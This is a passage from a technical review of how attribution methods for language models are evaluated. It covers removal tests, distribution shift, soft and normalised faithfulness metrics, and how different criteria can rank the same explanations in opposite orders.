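The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a short text labelled "Passage" about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. The reply contained the right year but was confused. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement was the ending of "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer. The label contains no information about the launch, so a person marking the relevant words would probably have ignored it.

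### New methods and their baselines

Shilpika and colleagues also compared their score with five other methods on six small models, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two further measures. Their score was the best or close to it in most cases, but they used only seven prompts. They tested neither LRP nor standard IG, so the experiment cannot rank one against the other. One baseline, gradient SHAP, is closely related to IG and averages slopes at points between a reference and the input.

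Pramanik and colleagues do test standard IG, on four models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, but they too leave out LRP. Their measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, are softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The test blanks a random part of each token's embedding, sized according to the token's score, instead of removing whole tokens. This avoids the need to choose a removal fraction, but makes the result depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Higher values are better for both measures.

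The table gives averages over three datasets: LongRA (related words separated by distracting sentences), TellMeWhy (questions about why characters act) and WikiBio (biographies). ReAgent scores a token by replacing it with plausible alternatives, and HETA is the researchers' own method.

| Model | IG: Soft-NC / Soft-NS | Attention rollout | ReAgent | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 1.60 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.12 | 1.45 / 0.37 | 7.77 / 2.18 |
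| Phi-3 14B | 1.63 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.11 | 1.46 / 0.39 | 8.17 / 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.13 / 0.46 | −1.48 / 0.21 | 1.33 / 0.36 | 7.40 / 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.20 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.11 | 1.46 / 0.39 | 7.67 / 2.27 |

HETA's lead is very large. Part of the score it gives each token is the change in the model's output when that token is masked, so it has some of the same advantage as Contrast-CAT, which runs deletion tests on the prompt it explains. That advantage probably doesn't explain most of the lead, because masking alone averaged 2.23 on Soft-NC in a separate test on GPT-J, compared with 9.78 for the full method.

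The baseline results are less convincing. Pramanik and colleagues write that ReAgent consistently ranks second, but IG scores higher than ReAgent in 11 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and measure. Four baselines, including ReAgent, have the same six scores on Phi-3 as on Qwen2.5. Separate runs on two models would almost never match to two decimal places in every column, so at least some of these figures are doubtful.

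Jantsch and colleagues also overstate their results in places. They write in the captions for Llama-2 and Qwen3 that LTP "consistently achieves the highest faithfulness", but mean attention beats it on IMDb with Llama-2, and another method, DePass, beats it on Known 1000 with Qwen3.

Researchers who introduce a method usually know how to get the best results from it, and they have less reason to put the same effort into its competitors. They also choose which competitors to include. The ranking among the baselines is therefore often better evidence than the new method's lead, since nobody had a stake in whether IG or mean attention scored higher. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* also compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP more fairly than most papers do, because its researchers invented neither method.

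Even a neutral comparison can be unfair to IG if the software uses too few steps or an unsuitable reference input. Readers cannot tell from a poor removal score whether the method or its settings caused it.

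## Whether removing parts of the input or model measures importance

Removal tests assume that if a model does worse without some tokens or rows, it relied on what they contained. But a prompt with half its embeddings set to zero is unlike anything in the training data, and a network missing a third of its rows was never trained to work in that state. The model may do worse simply because the conditions are so unusual, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

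Suppose zeroing a method's top tokens lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.30. Perhaps zeroing any set of that many tokens would lower it by 0.40, and only the other 0.20 comes from losing these particular words. The test measures only the total drop of 0.60. If the 0.40 were the same for every method, the test would still rank the methods correctly. However, removing a whole phrase damages a text differently from removing scattered words, so that part of the drop can depend on the method.

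### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) as a solution for image classifiers. The tester removes the top-ranked part of every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with such gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Recursive ROAR, which Andreas Madsen and colleagues developed for text in 2021, also recomputes the scores after each round of training. This helps when two words carry the same information, because the second word can rank highly in the new scores once the first is gone.

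However, a retrained model may rely on different inputs from the original. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data and the original model uses only the first. A model retrained without the first input can use the second and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the first input as unimportant, although the original model depended on it completely.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The audit of neuron rows by Eswar and colleagues covers seven rules, 18 removal fractions above zero and two removal orders, which makes 252 damaged versions of each model. Testing all of them takes three to nine hours per model on one graphics card. Retraining 252 models with billions of parameters would take vastly longer. F-Fidelity, a method that needs less computation, fine-tunes a model on damaged inputs before the test. But as *ICE* points out, this has to be done for each dataset and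 requires access to the weights, so it does not work for models available only through an API.

### Whether generic damage cancels

Eswar and colleagues do not retrain the model, and they give four reasons why distribution shift does not explain their results. Their main argument, mentioned earlier, is that both removal orders zero the same number of rows, so generic damage cancels in the validity gap.

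This does not follow, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Let P be the intact model's perplexity. Suppose that generic damage adds g to the loss in both runs, and that losing particular rows adds a further a in least-relevant-first removal and b in most-relevant-first removal. Then

validity gap = P · e^g · (e^b − e^a)

Generic damage multiplies the gap. If g is 5, the gap is about 148 times as large as it would be without generic damage. Subtracting the logarithms of the two perplexities does cancel it, leaving b − a. These are both measures for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30% removal:

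| Ranking | Validity gap | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
| Consensus-2 | 1.54 million | 10.1 |
| IG | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| Magnitude | 0.98 million | 0.7 |
| Mean activation | 0.79 million | 1.9 |
| Wanda, row version | 0.62 million | 1.0 |
| Random | −0.12 million | −0.2 |

LRP is far ahead of every other method on the validity gap, where weight magnitude is not far behind IG. LRP, IG and Consensus-2 are close together on the difference in loss and well ahead of the rest, with LRP the lowest of the three. The difference in loss therefore supports the audit's broad conclusion but not LRP's large lead.

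Even the difference in loss cancels generic damage only if g is the same in both runs. That is doubtful, because the two runs can take their rows from different layers, and damage in an early layer affects every layer after it.

A very high perplexity is also a poor measure of how much the removed rows mattered. On Qwen3-8B, zeroing LRP's top 5% of rows gave a perplexity of 1.29 billion, while zeroing its top 60% gave 151,000, about the same as guessing evenly over the vocabulary. Removing more rows lowered perplexity, presumably because the model no longer made confident mistakes. Eswar and colleagues advise reading the most extreme perplexities only as a sign that the model has collapsed, and that advice should probably cover most of their results from removing the most relevant rows first.

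### Random and layer-matched controls

They also argue that zeroing rows does not by itself create a positive gap, because random removal gives a gap that is near zero or negative. But the gap for random removal is −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B and −3.01 billion on Gemma-3-12B. These gaps are noise, since with a random ranking the two removal orders are just different random sets of rows. On Gemma-3-12B, the noise is large even as a difference in loss (−3.1). IG's difference of 27 on the same model is well beyond that, but a difference of 2 or 3 would mean little.

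Comparison with random removal provides better evidence. Zeroing a random 30% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows gives a perplexity of about 762,000, while zeroing the 30% ranked lowest by IG gives 98. If missing 30% of the rows were enough to cause the damage, both models would have collapsed. Distribution shift can raise perplexity even when the removed parts are unimportant, but it is unlikely to hide the damage from removing important ones. Low perplexity after removing the least relevant parts first is therefore more convincing evidence than high perplexity after removing the most relevant parts first.

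Comparisons with layer-matched controls, which remove random rows from the same layers, gave evidence against LRP in general text prediction at 30% removal but supported it in the refusal experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. For medical requests, the refusal rate was 0.77 after removing the rows LRP selected, compared with 0.003 for the controls.

The controls refused only 27% of hateful requests, compared with 49% for the unedited model, although Eswar and colleagues describe them as falling to near the baseline. Part of the reason may be that the control edits broke the model. The medical edit removes 10% of the rows, and removing a random 10% from the base version of this model raises its perplexity above 20,000. A model in that state probably writes nonsense, which a classifier would not label as a refusal. The researchers scored these controls only on refusals, so the comparison cannot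 separate the effect of choosing the wrong rows from the effect of breaking the model.

Their last argument is that the edited models still work, so the refusals are not just a symptom of damage. This argument is good for the hate and crime edits, where perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points, although accuracy on maths word problems fell by 0.22 to 0.34. It fails for many of the medical and legal edits, where removing about 10% of the rows reduced maths accuracy to zero and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 45 percentage points.

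The same standard applies to pruning. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a mean task accuracy of 0.671 when intact. With 10% of its rows removed, accuracy is 0.584 under IG and 0.580 under Consensus-2. At 50%, IG, LRP and Consensus-2 all score between 0.28 and 0.29, no better than random removal. Results are easier to interpret when a small fraction of rows is removed, because the model still works.

### Soft removal and normalised scores

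Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all top tokens alike and produce unnatural inputs. Their soft versions of these tests, the kind that Pramanik and colleagues used, remove tokens partially. The sufficiency test keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, and the comprehensiveness test uses one minus the score. A token with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps about 80% of its embedding in the sufficiency test.

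They also normalise the results, following earlier work. Let D(z) be the fall in the predicted class's probability when the altered input z replaces the full text, counted as zero if the probability rises. Then

normalised comprehensiveness = D(text without the top tokens) / D(empty input)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − D(top tokens alone) / D(empty input)

Higher scores are better for both normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency. In the earlier film review example, the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the top tokens and 0.85 with only those tokens. If an empty input gives 0.50, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.875. Normalised comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because removing the top tokens can lower the probability more than removing the whole review.

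For the ordinary "hard" versions, Zhao and Aletras average these values over the same five cutoffs as DeYoung and colleagues, which summarises a normalised removal curve. Normalising makes models and datasets easier to compare. It does not change the order of the methods on a single prompt, because it divides all their results by the same number. It can change the order over many prompts, because prompts on which the empty input barely changes the prediction get much more weight. For example, if D(empty input) is 0.02, a fall of 0.10 counts as 5. Normalising also does not remove distribution shift, since an input made entirely of zeros is itself unnatural. An average over five cutoffs still hides any point where two methods' curves cross.

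Zhao and Aletras compared the hard and soft tests by counting how often each rated a real attribution above random scores, using BERT and two similar models on four classification datasets. The rate rose from 0.394 with the hard test to 0.529 with the soft test for comprehensiveness, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but chance would give 0.5. Ties may explain some of the low rates, since two explanations that fail to lower the probability both score zero. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are better than random ones, which is one of the things removal tests are meant to check.

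Switching to soft removal also changed how the methods ranked. Under hard comprehensiveness, IG beat random scores more often than the other four methods did (0.428), and DeepLIFT ranked fourth (0.372). Under soft comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT ranked first (0.561) and IG fourth (0.516).

### Keeping the same amount of text

Soft removal introduced a bias of its own. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test. Both effects can raise its results. They measured the size of this effect for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb reviews:

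| Scores | Expected number of words kept | Uncorrected soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing scores a token by the effect of zeroing its representation. Random scores beat integrated gradients here, but they keep more than four times as many words.

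The correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ s_i^α = π, for a text of m tokens

Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.47. Squaring them (α = 2) gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.33. The order stays the same, and adjusting every method's scores to the same average makes the expected amount of text kept equal for all methods. Huang and Chan repeat the test for target averages from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

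The correction changed the rankings substantially. On IMDb sufficiency, random scores dropped to last place for both main models, Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing, which had been last on Llama, came first on one model and second on the other. The earlier comparison by Pramanik and colleagues used uncorrected soft tests, and their own method led by a wide margin. If the methods they compared had different average scores, those differences may explain some of that lead.

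The corrected results for IG are mixed. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over five datasets, IG ranked third of eight methods on sufficiency but last on comprehensiveness, at 0.366 compared with 0.377 for random scores. Huang and Chan found that attribution methods did better than random scores only when the target was above about one half. They don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the wrong tokens highest.

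The corrected test still has problems. Huang and Chan define it so that each random draw keeps or zeroes a token's whole embedding, whereas Zhao and Aletras zero individual numbers within the embedding. Every altered input therefore has missing tokens again, and the test is soft only on average over 15 draws. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may still differ from natural text. They also used the measures they report to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, which favours their method.

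They offer a second version of the test that alters the tokens but keeps the attention weights from the original prompt. The damaged prompt then can't redirect attention, so most of the change in output comes from the content of the altered tokens. The choice between the two versions resembles the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, and the test with frozen attention suits CP-LRP. Huang and Chan did not test either one.

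### Comparing with random token sets

*ICE* takes a different approach, and asks whether a method's top tokens do better than random sets of the same size. The procedure keeps the top 20% of tokens and computes how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(top tokens) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)]

It then repeats this with 50 random sets. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats. In the paper's example, a model gives a positive film review a score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50, so retention is 0.79. If this is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

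A win rate depends only on which result is larger, so one very large value cannot dominate it the way it can dominate the validity gap. One example is still weak evidence, because beating 46 of 50 sets gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10, by the paper's formula. The experiments therefore use 500 texts per dataset.

The framework also removes tokens in two ways. *Deletion* drops the other tokens, and *retrieval infill* replaces them with passages from other texts, after filtering out words that would give away the label. The table shows win rates for attention scores:

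| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the choice between deletion and infill reverses the ranking of the two methods tested. Gradient scores had a win rate of about 84% with deletion and 83% with infill. Attention's win rate changed much more, putting it slightly ahead of gradient scores in one test and far behind in the other. Such large gaps between the tests were unusual. Over 21 combinations of models and short-text datasets, the median gap for attention was 1.7 percentage points.

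*ICE* reports that attributions were worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations under deletion, 14 of them with gradient scores. In 16 of the 18, the win rate was only slightly low, between 40% and 50%, and some of that shortfall may come from ties with a random set, which do not count as wins. Only GPT-2's gradient scores on e-SNLI, at 29.5%, and DeepSeek's on news topics, at 39.1%, fall below 40%, the threshold for "anti-faithful" in the paper's chart.

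ICE compares the words a method selects with random sets of the same size, but it does not match the sets for grammar. A method that selects neighbouring words leaves a more natural fragment than scattered random words do, and it could score better for that reason alone. The main LLM experiments cover only attention and gradients, so they do not show how IG or LRP would perform. They also test only one share of tokens kept, and the paper notes that conclusions can reverse when that share changes.

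### Three criteria that reverse one another

The tests measure different things, so better controls would not make them all agree. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small example that uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, *infidelity*. Infidelity is the average squared error in using the scores to predict how much the output will fall when the input changes.

Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives the features these same scores, B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1, and C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. The last column adds a test that removes only the top feature, calculated from the same numbers.

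| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency, top two (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, top two (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, top one (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 | 2 |

Each of the three criteria ranks a different explanation first. The ranking depends just as much on the fraction of features removed. Explanation A is the best by comprehensiveness when the test removes one of the four features and the worst when it removes two. Noise and poor training can't cause these differences, because the function is fully known.

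Shanklin and colleagues describe every such test by three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original. The *assessment* is the rule for which response supports the explanation, such as a large or small fall. The *aggregation* is how the results are combined, usually by taking their mean.

The fraction of features removed is part of what a removal test measures, as are the weights when the test covers several fractions. If we average comprehensiveness over the top one and the top two features, A wins with 13, ahead of C with 10.5 and B with 9. The area under a removal curve also depends on a choice of weights, usually equal ones for equally spaced fractions. Removing 10% and removing 50% therefore test different things, and a method can win at only one of them without either measurement being wrong.

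Their formal framework covers only tests that change the input of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR and the zeroing of neuron rows.

### Whether purpose can settle the choice

Researchers who propose a corrected test generally treat disagreement as a flaw to fix. Huang and Chan call theirs "a rigorous framework" for comparing methods, and Eswar and colleagues say their design overcomes the objection about distribution shift. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no fix can settle which test is right in general, because an explanation alone leaves unclear what is being claimed. A list of top tokens could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The user's purpose has to determine which claim to test.

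They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The Shapley ranking is therefore a poor choice if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their position.

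Even here, the purpose of an explanation does not fully determine how to measure importance. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in a ranking based on single corrections. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the setting does not determine how to handle such cases.

The two views are partly compatible. A test is flawed for any purpose if it lets one method keep 80 words and another 8, or if generic damage can multiply the gap it measures. Correcting these flaws improves the test but does not determine what fraction to remove. Someone who wants to delete 10% of a model's rows needs a test that removes the least relevant 10%, while someone who will read only five highlighted words needs a test of the top five.

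Whether distribution shift is a problem also depends on the purpose of the test. If a developer will run a pruned model without retraining it, the test should include any harm from the network's unusual state, because that harm will also occur in use. If the developer plans to retrain the model, the test should include retraining. If the goal is to learn what the rows do in the intact model, harm from the unusual state is a source of error. IG's perplexity of 98 after removing 30% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows directly measures the quality of the pruned model, but it is only indirect evidence about how the original model works.
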